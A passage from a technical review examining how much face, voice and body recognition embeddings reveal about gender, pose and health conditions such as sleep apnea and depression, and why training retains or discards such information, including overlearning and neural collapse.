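The scores below use different scales, so they can be compared only within a study. Each pair of scores from Terhörst and colleagues lists FaceNet first and ArcFace second, both on CelebA.

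| Attribute | Study | Model | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | Parde and colleagues | Two early face networks | Within 8.1 and 8.6 degrees | None given |
| Still or video | Parde and colleagues | Same | 87.1%, 93.3% | None given |
| Recorded gender | Terhörst and colleagues | FaceNet, ArcFace | 98.9%, 98.4% | 50% |
| Eyeglasses | Terhörst and colleagues | Same | 97.3%, 90.6% | 50% |
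| Young | Terhörst and colleagues | Same | 85.5%, 83.6% | 50% |
| Mouth slightly open | Terhörst and colleagues | Same | 74.5%, 67.5% | 50% |
| Seven attributes of drawn faces | Rubab and colleagues | Four face encoders | 76–83% | 58–63% (ceiling 83–87%) |
| Body mass index | Pal and colleagues | SemReID, PFD | 0.57, 1.23 nats | 0 |
| Recorded gender | Pal and colleagues | Same | 0.16, 0.43 nats | 0 (maximum 0.69) |
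| Yaw | Pal and colleagues | Same | 0.01, 0.41 nats | 0 |

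## What voice embeddings reveal, and how much health can be read from identity embeddings

Speaker recognition networks learn from recordings labelled with the speaker's name, as face recognition networks learn from labelled photographs. *Probing the Information Encoded in X-Vectors* (Raj, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) studied what was then a leading design. The network receives 30 numbers for each 25-millisecond frame of sound, roughly the energy in different frequency bands. Five layers process the frames, and each output of the fifth layer depends on 15 frames. A pooling layer then takes the mean and standard deviation of these outputs over the whole recording, which gives 3,000 numbers for a clip of any length. The next layer compresses them into the embedding, called an x-vector, and the last layers identify the speaker. Raj and colleagues trained the network on 1.09 million clips of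 5,994 people.

Pooling discards the order of the sounds, except within those short windows, and the training loss has no term for what anyone said, but the probes still recovered a good deal of the wording. Raj and colleagues used 2,484 recordings of 62 people speaking short phrases, and added copies with background music, babble or noise. From x-vectors of 512 numbers, a probe with one hidden layer identified ten common phrases with an F1 score of 0.80. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Another probe picked the right recording session out of more than 800 about 45% of the time. Someone who knew the speaker and guessed among that person's sessions would be right about 7% of the time.

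These scores probably overstate how much the embeddings reveal about wording or microphone. Raj and colleagues tested on a tenth of the clips and do not mention keeping the four versions of each recording together when splitting the data, so a probe could have been trained on the same utterances it was tested on, with different background noise. Recognising a particular recording still takes information beyond the speaker's identity, but we can't tell from the scores which information the probe used.

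Background noise became harder to identify from the embeddings when the network had trained on noisy and echoing copies of its clips. Raj and colleagues describe this as trading noise information for speaker information. The gender probe's accuracy rose to nearly 99%.

In *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-Related Tasks*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2022) compared x-vectors with three other speaker embeddings, including ECAPA-TDNN, a more accurate successor. Probes were up to 93.5% accurate at identifying which of 20 keywords someone had said, and up to 86.2% accurate at identifying which of 232 recordings a clip came from. The second figure is hard to interpret because, if most people appear in only one recording, recognising the speaker is usually enough to identify the recording.

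Probes were much less accurate at recovering other information. They chose among five emotions with 50% to 56% accuracy. On the meaning of a spoken command, they scored below 30%, except with x-vectors (59.7%). They scored below 40% on the type of scene, such as a drama or a vlog, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the embeddings hold little or no information about it. But there were eleven scene types, so random guessing would be right only about 9% of the time. A better baseline would be the share of the most common type, which they don't report.

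### Sleep apnea in a counting task

In *HPP-Voice*, a larger study, Krongauz, Pinto and colleagues (2025) tested whether speaker embeddings also reveal illness. They collected 7,188 recordings of 6,760 Hebrew-speaking adults counting aloud for 30 seconds, and linked them to 15 conditions, from asthma to anxiety. They compared 14 embedding models, none trained on diagnoses, by fitting a separate classifier to each model's embeddings of the first five seconds of speech.

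The first problem was that every set of voice features predicted gender, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.98. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a classifier scores a random person with the attribute higher than a random person without it, so chance is 0.5.

Sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, affected 14.9% of the men and 4.7% of the women. At those rates, a classifier given only each person's gender would reach an AUC of about 0.65 for apnea. Krongauz and colleagues therefore analysed men and women separately. After quality checks and removing repeat visits, they had recordings of 1,993 men and 2,150 women. They also gave each classifier the person's age and compared its performance with that of a classifier given only age.

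For apnea in men, the best embedding was an x-vector, with an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for age alone and 0.56 for a standard set of hand-designed sound features. Two other speaker models in the comparison trained on the study's own recordings, but the x-vector model trained on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech, so its result is a clean test of a frozen identity embedding. The network learned only to tell celebrities apart, yet its embeddings carried some information about apnea in speakers outside its training data.

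For an individual, 0.64 is very weak. In 36 of 100 pairs of one man with apnea and one without, the classifier gives the higher score to the man without it. Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and an insurer sets a threshold that flags 20% of men without apnea. The same threshold would flag about 37% of men with apnea. Of 1,000 men like those in the study, about 225 would be flagged, and 55 of them would have apnea. A flagged man's chance of having apnea would be 24%, compared with 15% before the test.

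It is less certain that the signal is apnea at all. Obesity is a major risk factor for apnea, and Krongauz and colleagues report no adjustment for body mass index, which was the most strongly encoded attribute in the body embeddings. The x-vector may instead reflect how heavier men's voices sound. It was also the best of many models, and selecting the best model tends to overstate its performance. The significance tests compare 20 runs on the same men, so they measure how repeatable the procedure is, not how well it would work on new people.

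Microphone differences probably don't explain the result, since everyone used studio equipment in a controlled laboratory. The labels are also better than usual because they come from three nights of monitoring, although men who only reported having apnea also counted as cases.

The data on the other 14 conditions come entirely from self-reports. In men, the best speaker-focused models reached 0.61 for asthma and 0.65 for insomnia, compared with 0.56 and 0.59 for general speech models. However, only 1.2% of men reported insomnia, or about two dozen in this sample. In women, the best scores were 0.61 for smoking, from a model that identifies who speaks when, and 0.59 for anxiety, from a model adapted to Hebrew.

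### Depression, dementia and silent recordings

The results for depression are similar. In *Manifestation of depression in speech overlaps with characteristics used to represent and recognize speaker identity*, Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023) used frozen ECAPA-TDNN embeddings to detect depression in people outside the training data. Balanced accuracy was 63% on 219 clinical interviews from the DAIC-WOZ dataset and 57% on recordings of 514 people in a second dataset. The general speech model wav2vec 2.0 scored lower, at 55% and 52%.

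Dumpala and colleagues checked that age and sex did not explain the result. On the second set, a classifier given only age and sex had an F1 of 0.16 for the depressed group, compared with 0.34 for one given the embeddings. The comparison is weak because always answering "depressed" would score 0.36. The embeddings' balanced accuracy of 57%, a little above chance, is a fairer summary.

The study also followed 65 people over time. The more someone's depression score had changed between two recordings, the less similar the two embeddings were, and the more errors occurred in a speaker recognition test. This suggests that identity training had not fully removed a transient attribute. Longer gaps between recordings could produce the same pattern, though, because both moods and voices have more time to change.

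A more serious objection is that clinical recordings can reveal a diagnosis even in the parts without speech. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) cite an earlier study that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus. Jouaiti and Ma tested five other collections, comparing full recordings with only the segments that a speech detector marked as non-speech.

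Using wav2vec 2.0 embeddings, probes detected depression in DAIC-WOZ as well from silence as from the full recordings (both had an F1 of 0.74, weighted by class size). They detected dysarthria, slurred speech caused by poor muscle control, slightly better from silence, with an F1 of 0.90 against 0.87. In a collection of recordings of people who stutter, probes identified the recording location from silence with an F1 of 0.89. If a clinic records its patients in one room and its healthy volunteers in another, a probe can tell the two groups apart by the room.

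Some of this evidence is weak. Always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on DAIC-WOZ, so neither score of 0.74 is impressive. The dysarthria collection, TORGO, has only 15 speakers, so a fifth of them is three people. Silent segments can also contain breathing, which may carry real signs of illness. For one set of Parkinson's recordings made on a smartphone, removing the speech lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.46, so the voice did matter there.

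These problems make the highest dementia scores hard to trust. In *Prosody-Driven Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection*, Woszczyk, Aloufi and Demetriou (2024) detected dementia using embeddings from an ECAPA-TDNN encoder trained on VoxCeleb. The F1 scores were 0.81 and 0.73 on two test sets from DementiaBank, the archive that also holds the Pitt corpus. But the same people appeared in the training and test data, so a classifier could score well by identifying patients whose diagnoses were in its training data. The embeddings carried enough information to identify some speakers, since another classifier did so with an F1 of 0.33 on the first set.

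### Embeddings trained on health also identify people

Embeddings trained to detect illness can also reveal who is speaking. In *WavRx*, Zhu and Falk (2024) trained a network on illness labels, using one branch that follows rapid changes in the sound and another that follows slower rhythms such as breathing. For the 15 people in TORGO, a simple classifier trained on the health embeddings of a tenth of each person's clips identified the speaker correctly 71.1% of the time. Embeddings from a network trained for speaker recognition scored 71.5%. With only the fast branch, the health embeddings scored 90.2%.

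The full network identifies speakers correctly 71.1% of the time, a substantial leak given that guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Zhu and Falk present the network as protecting privacy, and it does identify people less well than the fast branch alone. The speaker recognition baseline is also unusually weak here, which they attribute to its training on healthy voices. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends the finding to models meant for general sounds. Their embeddings revealed both speaker identity and gender, though how much they revealed varied widely between models.

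However, health and identity can be separated to some extent. *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (2026) describes a detector for flare-ups of the two lung diseases. Its AUC on unseen speakers was 0.60. Adversarial training cut speaker verification accuracy from 69% to 55% (chance is 50%) without changing the AUC.

*WavRx* also shows how much a network gains from training on illness directly. On recordings of 6,623 people, some of whom reported respiratory symptoms, the full network had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for a classifier on ECAPA-TDNN embeddings. On a larger and less carefully balanced set of 24,134 people, the figures were 0.69 and 0.58. Zhu and Falk do not specify whether the ECAPA-TDNN encoder stayed frozen. If it was fine-tuned, the frozen embeddings would probably have scored even lower.

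### Health in face recognition networks

Most published work on health in photographs uses networks trained for that purpose, so it shows what health information a photo contains rather than how much of it a frozen identity embedding keeps. FaceAge, for example, learned to estimate age from photos of 58,851 people presumed healthy. According to the review *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, the gap between its estimate and a cancer patient's actual age helps predict survival. *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images* (2025) describes a network trained on 24,000 Wikipedia portraits to predict remaining years of life, with an average error of 8.3 years.

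As a baseline for their own face model, Borets and Botman (2026), in *MeFEm*, trained a probe to predict body mass index from the embeddings of an ArcFace face-recognition network. The probe explained 48% of the variance, with an average error of 3.6 units, or about 11 kilograms for someone 1.75 metres tall. Their own model, which learned from 6.4 million face images without identity labels, reached 51%, and a general image model reached 43%. Training on identity evidently does not prevent a network from encoding weight. However, Borets and Botman do not say whether photos of the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, and some of the heights and weights are self-reported.

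They tried to predict blood values and blood pressure only with their own model, mostly without success. Its predictions of cholesterol and diastolic pressure were worse than always guessing the average. It predicted haemoglobin best, explaining up to 26% of the variance, but men usually have more haemoglobin than women, so a model that recognised only gender would also predict it to some extent.

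The study with the most striking medical score has the weakest design. In *Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020) froze the convolutional layers of a face recognition network and trained new layers on top to separate cancer patients from other people. The AUC was 0.94, but all 8,124 patients came from one hospital, and the 8,124 comparison photos came from a public collection. They matched age and sex and masked the background, but that does not remove differences in camera, lighting or image compression. Body embeddings can reveal which collection an image came from, and here that would be enough to identify the cancer patients. Treatment may also have changed the patients' faces. Photos of healthy visitors taken at the same hospital with the same camera would have been a much better control.

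### Health compared with gender

HPP-Voice allows the fairest comparison because its gender and apnea scores come from the same recordings. If we again assume bell curves of equal width, we can convert an AUC into the balanced accuracy of the best single threshold. For an attribute that half the people have, that accuracy gives a lower bound on the information about the attribute.

| Prediction | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Minimum information |
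|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, best voice features | 0.98 | 93% | 0.6 bits |
| Gender, worst voice features | 0.92 | 84% | 0.4 bits |
| Apnea in men, x-vector and age | 0.64 | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| Apnea in men, age only | 0.57 | 55% | 0.01 bits |

By this estimate, the voice features give at least ten times as much information about gender as the x-vector gives about apnea, even with age included. Five seconds of counting may contain little evidence of apnea, since the x-vector outperformed general speech models that had never trained on identity. The gap therefore does not show that identity training discarded the signs of the disease. For respiratory symptoms, a network trained on illness did clearly better than the speaker embedding, so the recording contained more evidence than the probe could get from the embedding.

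## Why training keeps information the objective did not ask for

Identity embeddings reveal gender, glasses, head angle and, weakly, sleep apnea, although their training loss depends only on who the person is. There is evidence for four explanations. The information may pass through the network whatever its weights are. It may help to separate people, in which case training indirectly rewards keeping it. It may come with general features that the network needs for its task anyway. Or it may remain because nothing in the loss removes it. Several of these explanations can be true of the same attribute, and most experiments fit more than one.

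### What an untrained network passes on

A network starts training with random weights, so probing it before training shows what the architecture preserves on its own. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of single objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently, with seven values of each. They probed two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, before any training. A linear probe identified the colour perfectly in both. It was less accurate for shape and texture, but still beat the chance rate of 14%. In a second set, each picture showed a large letter built from copies of a small one. Probes identified each letter more than 60% of the time from untrained AlexNet and about 25% of the time from untrained ResNet-50, compared with 4% by chance.

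Random weights preserve this much because each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the inputs, usually with negative results set to zero. One random sum reveals little about a picture, but several hundred different sums constrain it tightly, much as several hundred equations can determine several hundred unknowns.

Untrained layers with random weights can make a picture easier to classify. On handwritten digits, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that such layers cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) reports a harder test, on photos of 1,000 kinds of object. A linear classifier was right 3.4% of the time using the 150,000 pixel values and 10.3% using 4,096 outputs of untrained networks. The networks had only rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier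 can use more easily.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) compares trained and random weights in 13 image networks, one layer at a time. The researchers gave each layer its normal input and fitted a linear decoder to rebuild that input from the layer's output, first with the trained weights and then with random ones. They scored each layer by R², the share of the input's variance that the decoder recovers. In 10 of the 13 networks, the trained layers scored lower on average than the random ones, but the differences were mostly small. The average difference (trained minus random) ranged from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in one ResNet-18. In four networks it was smaller than 0.01 in size, which is within the uncertainty from the choice of decoder.

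Layers do lose information, with or without training. In seven of the nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, R² fell from close to 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, excluding layers that process only one position at a time. The best predictor of R² was the number of directions in which the input varied, relative to the number of outputs. A narrow layer loses detail whatever its weights are, but gender can be encoded in one bit, so it can survive a layer that loses most of the picture. Only the layer under test had random weights, so the results do not describe a fully untrained network.

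Hermann and Lampinen found that training only partly suppresses irrelevant properties. When they trained a network to name one property, a probe's accuracy on that property rose, unless it was already perfect. The probe's accuracy on the other properties fell below the untrained network's level but stayed above chance. Inheritance alone would have left accuracy on those properties unchanged.

A probe's accuracy can hide what training contributes to a language model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that probes score surprisingly well on untrained models, and instead compares description lengths, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the embeddings. Trained and untrained models differ greatly on this measure, because description length reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it.

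### Attributes that help to tell people apart

Suppose a network has to name one of the 85,000 people in ArcFace's training set. With no information, its average log-loss is log₂ 85,000, or about 16.4 bits. If half of the people are women, an encoder that represents only gender halves the number of candidates and reduces the loss by 1 bit. No yes-or-no attribute can reduce it more. A permanent attribute that 1% of people have reduces it by only 0.08 bits on average. ArcFace's margin changes the numbers but not the pattern, so training pushes the network strongly to represent gender and only weakly to represent rare traits.

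If recognition is perfect, the embedding must contain every permanent attribute. Each person has one value of such an attribute, so anyone who can recover a person's identity from the embedding can also look up the attribute, leaving no uncertainty about it. An embedding independent of the attribute would leave all of that uncertainty in place. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *TEMPER* that an embedding from which identity is recoverable cannot be independent of the attribute.

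The chain rule for mutual information shows how large the conflict is:

$$I(Z;Y) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;Y \mid C) \le I(Z;C) + H(Y \mid C)$$

An embedding's information about a person's identity is its information about the attribute plus whatever it adds about identity once the attribute is known. The added information cannot exceed the uncertainty about who the person is among people with the same attribute.

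Suppose a system must identify one of 1,000 people, 500 men and 500 women, who are all equally likely to appear. This requires log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. If the embedding is independent of gender, the first term on the right is zero and the second is at most log₂ 500, or 8.97 bits, so the embedding is one bit short. If each person has a single vector, the best arrangement uses 500 vectors, each shared by one man and one woman. The system can then narrow every photo down to two people but has to guess between them. Pairing two men would break the independence from gender, because their shared vector would reveal that the person is a man.

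The same formula gives the minimum amount of gender information in embeddings that are not fully independent of gender. An embedding that carries 9.5 bits about identity in this group must carry at least 0.53 bits about gender.

The 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs, and 500 of those pairs share a vector. Any threshold that accepts a person's own photos also accepts these pairs, so the false match rate is at least 1 in 999, about a thousand times the one-in-a-million rate at which the Iris ID algorithm was scored. With a million people, the same pairing would cause a false match rate of only about one in a million. The lowest false match rate possible in theory when gender is hidden therefore falls as the population grows, though practical methods can produce a higher rate.

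This derivation proves that the attribute is present, but a probe may still be unable to read it for new people. For example, an encoder could give each of the 1,000 people a random code. The codes would identify everyone, so someone with the full list could look up each person's gender. Yet a probe trained on 900 of the people would do no better than chance on the other 100. For this reason, Öztürk and colleagues count only predictions about people for whom the attacker has no labels. An attacker who already has a labelled template of a person can match it to another template of that person and copy the label, and no removal method that preserves recognition can prevent this.

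Real encoders cannot rely on random codes because they have to recognise people who were not in the training set. They have to compute a stranger's embedding only from features visible in the picture, and many of those features, such as the shape of the jaw, differ on average between men and women. This is probably why probes for gender work so well on new people, although the argument only establishes what encoders are likely to learn.

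A useful attribute does not always end up in the embedding either. In another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, two properties matched perfectly, so the network could solve its task with either. It favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order in which probes ranked them by ease of reading before training. The less favoured property sometimes became harder to read than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the right answer every time. Faces offer many overlapping cues to identity, so an encoder may neglect one that would have worked well by itself.

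### Features that serve many tasks

Usefulness cannot explain why a network represents attributes unrelated to its task. In their work on overlearning, Song and Shmatikov trained seven networks, each on a narrow task, and then trained a second classifier to predict a different attribute from each network's last hidden layer.

| What the network learned to predict | Attribute tested | Accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer |
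|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from faces | Race | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Gender, from faces | Which of 500 people | 33.7% | 1.4% |
| Identity, from heads | Whether two heads come from one photo | 88.0% | 68.5% |
| Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 38.5% | 6.9% |
| Score of a review | Which of 137 authors | 33.1% | 15.9% |
| A mortality index, from medical records | Age range | 32.5% | 16.0% |

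Some of these attributes are related to the task. Each person in the second row has one recorded gender, and a bedroom is always indoors, so the answer the network was trained to give already narrows the options. That would roughly double the 1.4% success rate expected from guessing, which is still far below the measured 31% and 34%. The third row is the closest to face recognition, and its attribute is transient. However, the convolutional layers of that network and of the scene network had already been trained on ImageNet's object categories, so part of their results may come from a much broader objective.

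The race result is more informative because Song and Shmatikov repeated the experiment with networks trained on faces of only one race: White, Black, Asian or Indian. The second classifier could still predict race from these networks with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, compared with 62.2% from the network trained on all four races. Race did not vary within each single-race training set, so it could not have helped those networks tell men from women. The second classifier, however, was trained on faces of all four races.

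Song and Shmatikov attribute this to general low-level features. A network that classifies faces by gender needs to detect edges, contrasts and the outlines of eyes and mouths, and the same features help a classifier to recognise race. They suggest that some tasks may be impossible to learn without such features, and their attempts to train the attributes away had limited success. But the experiment doesn't show whether the race classifier relied on features learned for gender or on information that would pass from the image through any network. They compared that classifier with guessing, not with one on an untrained network, which might also have done well.

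Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the two. They fine-tuned each network to predict the new attribute, using 2% to 10% as much data as in the original training, and compared it with a network trained from random weights on the same data. For race, the fine-tuned network was 4.7 percentage points more accurate with the smallest amount of data and 2.2 points more accurate with the largest. The advantage reached 15 points for identifying people and 13 points for identifying who wrote a tweet. The network trained from random weights also started with whatever random layers pass on, so the original training must have contributed something extra. For medical records, the original training had no clear benefit, with differences between −1.2 and +0.4 points. The paper nevertheless states that the fine-tuned models always did better.

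Song and Shmatikov used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) to find where in the network the tasks overlap. CKA scores two layers from 0 to 1 by how closely the similarities between inputs in one layer match those in the other. They compared networks trained on gender with networks trained on race or identity. The lower layers of the two networks were similar from very early in training, but the lower layers of one had little in common with the upper layers of the other. When the second task was identity, the upper layers were similar too. This is less surprising, since separating men from women helps a network recognise individuals.

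Similarity between the lower layers of two trained networks could also mean that neither has moved far from its random starting point. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on different tasks resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other. They probed upper layers, where one would expect networks trained on different tasks to differ most, so the lower layers may still converge on common features. But a comparison between two trained networks is incomplete without an untrained network as a baseline.

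To investigate why overlearning happens, Song and Shmatikov trained one gender classifier on photos of 50 people and another on photos of 500, with the same number of photos and the same settings. The layers of the 50-person network stayed closer to their random starting state. The researchers conjecture that a network can fit simple data with a simple solution but must learn features more general than its task to fit varied data. Modern face encoders train on tens of thousands of people, so by this reasoning they should overlearn a great deal. The evidence from this experiment is indirect because it measures how far the layers moved, not how much a probe could read from them.

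### What the loss leaves alone

None of this explains why training doesn't clear out what it has no use for. Part of the answer is that the loss may not depend on it. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, describe a case where this is exact. The last layer of many networks multiplies the embedding *h* by a matrix *W* to produce the output. One can split *h* into a part that affects the output and a part that *W* turns into zero:

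$$Wh = W(h_\parallel + h_\perp) = Wh_\parallel$$

The loss depends only on the output, so changing the part of an embedding that doesn't affect the output doesn't change the loss. For example, one network sorts small photos into 100 categories using an embedding of 192 numbers. At least 92 directions in that embedding don't affect the output, so the loss doesn't restrict what they contain.

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk tested whether free directions pick up information during training. They fixed random directions in advance and measured how closely these tracked the finished network's error on each example. In a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces, one measure of association in the free directions rose from 0.009 to 0.015, while another stayed between 0.016 and 0.017. In the network that sorts photos, the association remained near its starting level. Free directions exist, but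 this kind of information hardly accumulated in them by itself. Other information, such as pose or gender, might behave differently.

Training a network to identify faces leaves less freedom of this kind. ArcFace's last layer has one row for each of 85,000 people and only 512 columns, so every direction in the embedding probably affects the layer's output. FaceNet's loss uses distances, which depend on every number in the embedding. The freedom comes instead from how quickly these losses approach zero.

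At the end of ArcFace training, an image's embedding is about 30 degrees from its own person's centre. The margin raises this angle to about 59 degrees. With the scale of 64, the term for the correct person is then e³³. If all other centres are at right angles to the embedding, their terms add up to 85,000, or about e¹¹. The loss is therefore about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and moving the embedding closer to its centre reduces it by almost nothing. At 30 degrees, a quarter of the embedding's squared length still points away from the centre, and that quarter can vary from photo to photo with the angle of the head or a pair of glasses. Lookalikes' centres are closer than a right angle, so the loss still favours moving the embedding somewhat when a person has lookalikes.

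FaceNet's loss falls to exactly zero once a matching photo is closer to the anchor photo than a photo of someone else is, by a set margin. If the other person's photo is at a squared distance of 1.5 from the anchor, the matching photo can be as far away as 1.3 without any penalty. Other losses keep pulling each person's photos together, which leaves less room for differences between them.

### Why pose and glasses are the harder case

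The derivation about men and women does not apply to transient attributes such as pose, because identity does not determine them. An encoder could recognize people perfectly while mapping every photo of a person to the same vector, which would reveal nothing about the pose in a particular photo. Training pushes the encoder in this direction, because a change of pose moves the embeddings of matching photos apart, which the loss penalizes. Slack in the loss explains why some pose information survives, but not why pose can become easier to read in deeper layers of networks trained to name objects.

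In 2016, neuroscientists reported recordings from the visual system of macaque monkeys viewing 5,760 images of 64 objects, including cars, chairs and faces. The objects varied in position, size and pose and appeared on unrelated backgrounds. Linear readouts recovered position, size and pose better from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition, than from V4, an earlier area. An artificial network trained only to name objects showed the same pattern, with the best readouts coming from its top hidden layer. The pixels already contain an object's position, but it is mixed up with the object's shape and the background. A network that has found the object makes its position explicit, so a linear readout can recover it better from the deeper layers even though they contain no additional information about it.

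Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether a network uses such information. They placed a digit or an item of clothing among fragments of other objects and trained a network to name the intact object, which could be any of 20 kinds. The network is recurrent, meaning that it feeds its later layers' results back to earlier ones, and it processes each image in four steps. It named 81.2% of the objects correctly, compared with 5% by chance. Linear probes for the object's location, orientation and size, with two possible values each, were right 65.2% of the time after the first step and 84.9% after the fourth.

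They then replaced the feedback with feedback from an altered image, such as one with the object moved. This reduced accuracy more than changing the feedback by the same amount in a random direction. So the network was using location to select which part of the picture to process, and it used orientation and size as well. Location is especially useful when the rest of the picture is clutter. A face encoder usually receives a tightly cropped face, so it may gain less from location, though the angle of the head could still help it interpret the distance between the eyes.

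*Improved Deep Learning of Object Category Using Pose Information* supports the same conclusion. Its experiments use a dataset of 22 million images of 704 objects on a turntable. Adding the object's pose as a second training target improved object classification by 6%. If classifying objects well required discarding pose, the extra target should have made classification worse.

A network can also keep information about pose without confusing it with identity, provided that the two vary along different directions in the embedding. *Challenging the Classical View* proposes, similarly, that a network must represent both identity and facial expression to separate them. If so, training on identity alone should produce information about expression, and the two should become more distinct in later layers. Comparisons of object-recognition networks with an untrained ResNet-50 support the general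 idea. Training made the directions for pose, viewpoint, background and lighting more distinct from those for other properties. It typically made the embeddings less sensitive to background and lighting but more sensitive to pose and viewpoint.

Later recordings from macaques suggest that the information may have more than one role. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* found that orientation could be read from the earliest visual areas to the inferior temporal cortex. It was concentrated in dense clusters in the middle areas and spread out again in the late ones. In the late areas, the sites that responded to orientation did not respond selectively to complex objects, and neither did the orientation-responsive units in the top layers of artificial networks. The researchers interpret this as the same information serving different purposes at different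 stages, but reading information from brain activity cannot establish what it is for.

Keeping pose and identity in separate directions helps less in face and body recognition, where the system compares whole embeddings by distance. Every direction counts towards that distance, so pose information pushes photos of the same person apart even when it is separate from identity. One would therefore expect an identity network to build up pose information in its middle layers, where it is useful, and reduce it towards the end. This fits the body recognition network PFD, in which Pal and colleagues' estimate for yaw peaked in the middle layers.

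## When training does throw information away

Training a network to recognize identity weakens its information about pose without removing it, but some networks lose much more. In the clearest case, a network learns early in training to tell several kinds of object apart and later merges them, because its labels put them in one class.

### Neural collapse

Engineers usually keep training a classifier after it labels every training example correctly, because the loss can still fall. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studied the embeddings in this late phase. The researchers trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image collections, for 300 to 350 passes through the data. They then analysed the most accurate network for each combination of design and collection.

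In the last layer, the embeddings of each class's training examples converged on their average. The class averages spread out until they were equally far from their common centre and as far from each other as possible. The classifier's weight vectors lined up with these averages, and the classifier came to pick the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse.

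If a network gave every photo of a cat exactly the same vector, that vector would carry no information about the cat's colour or position. The same collapse in a gender classifier would leave only one bit, which of the two labels applies. In a network trained to identify individual people, it would erase pose and glasses but keep permanent attributes such as recorded gender.

To measure the spread within classes, let *h* be the embedding of example *i* of class *c*, μ with subscript *c* the average for that class, and μ with subscript *G* the average over all *C* classes. Then

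$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, so the formula divides the spread within classes by the spread between class averages, direction by direction. The result approaches zero as the classes collapse.

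However, this measure covers only directions in which the class averages differ, and the averages of *C* classes differ in at most *C* − 1 directions. With ten classes and an embedding of 512 numbers, it covers at most nine directions, so images of one class could vary in the other 503 without changing the score. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) defines a version that counts every direction by dividing one total variance by the other.

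### Fine structure inside a collapsed class

A network with a low score can therefore still represent distinctions that its training labels leave out. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it showed neural collapse. Then, without using the original labels, they split each of the five groups of embeddings into two clusters and trained a linear classifier to predict the clusters. The classifier identified the original ten classes in test photos with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels, whereas guessing from the merged label alone would be right half the time. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

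Yang and colleagues found the hidden structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the training settings and on how different the merged classes were. When they trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, which put similar things together, bicycles blended with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains stayed distinct from bicycles. The difference between photos of one person with and without glasses seems closer to that between bicycles and motorcycles than to that between aeroplanes and dogs. Yet probes can easily detect glasses from face embeddings, so face encoders have probably not collapsed very far.

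A small spread can hold as much information as a large one if nothing blurs it. Sakamoto and Sato make this precise by scaling embeddings so that the longest has length 1, then adding random noise of variance σ² to each number. The information that the noisy embedding *Z* carries about the input *X*, beyond the label *Y*, then has an upper limit:

$$I(Z;X \mid Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left\|\tilde g(X)-\mathbb{E}[\tilde g(X)\mid Y]\right\|^2$$

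Here g̃(X) is the scaled embedding, and the expectation on the right is the average squared distance from the class average. The formula guarantees less than 1 bit of extra information only if this average squared distance is below about 1.4σ². If the only noise is a rounding error of one part in ten million, typical examples would have to lie within about that distance of their class average. The actual extra information may drop below 1 bit at larger distances, but the formula can't guarantee it.

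Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, and researchers disagree about whether it extends to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 did not collapse on test images. In several settings, more collapse on the training images was associated with worse results on test images or other tasks. But Yang and colleagues cite a study by Galanti and colleagues in which collapse extended to test images and even to new classes. New classes matter in face recognition because the people enrolled are not those in the training set.

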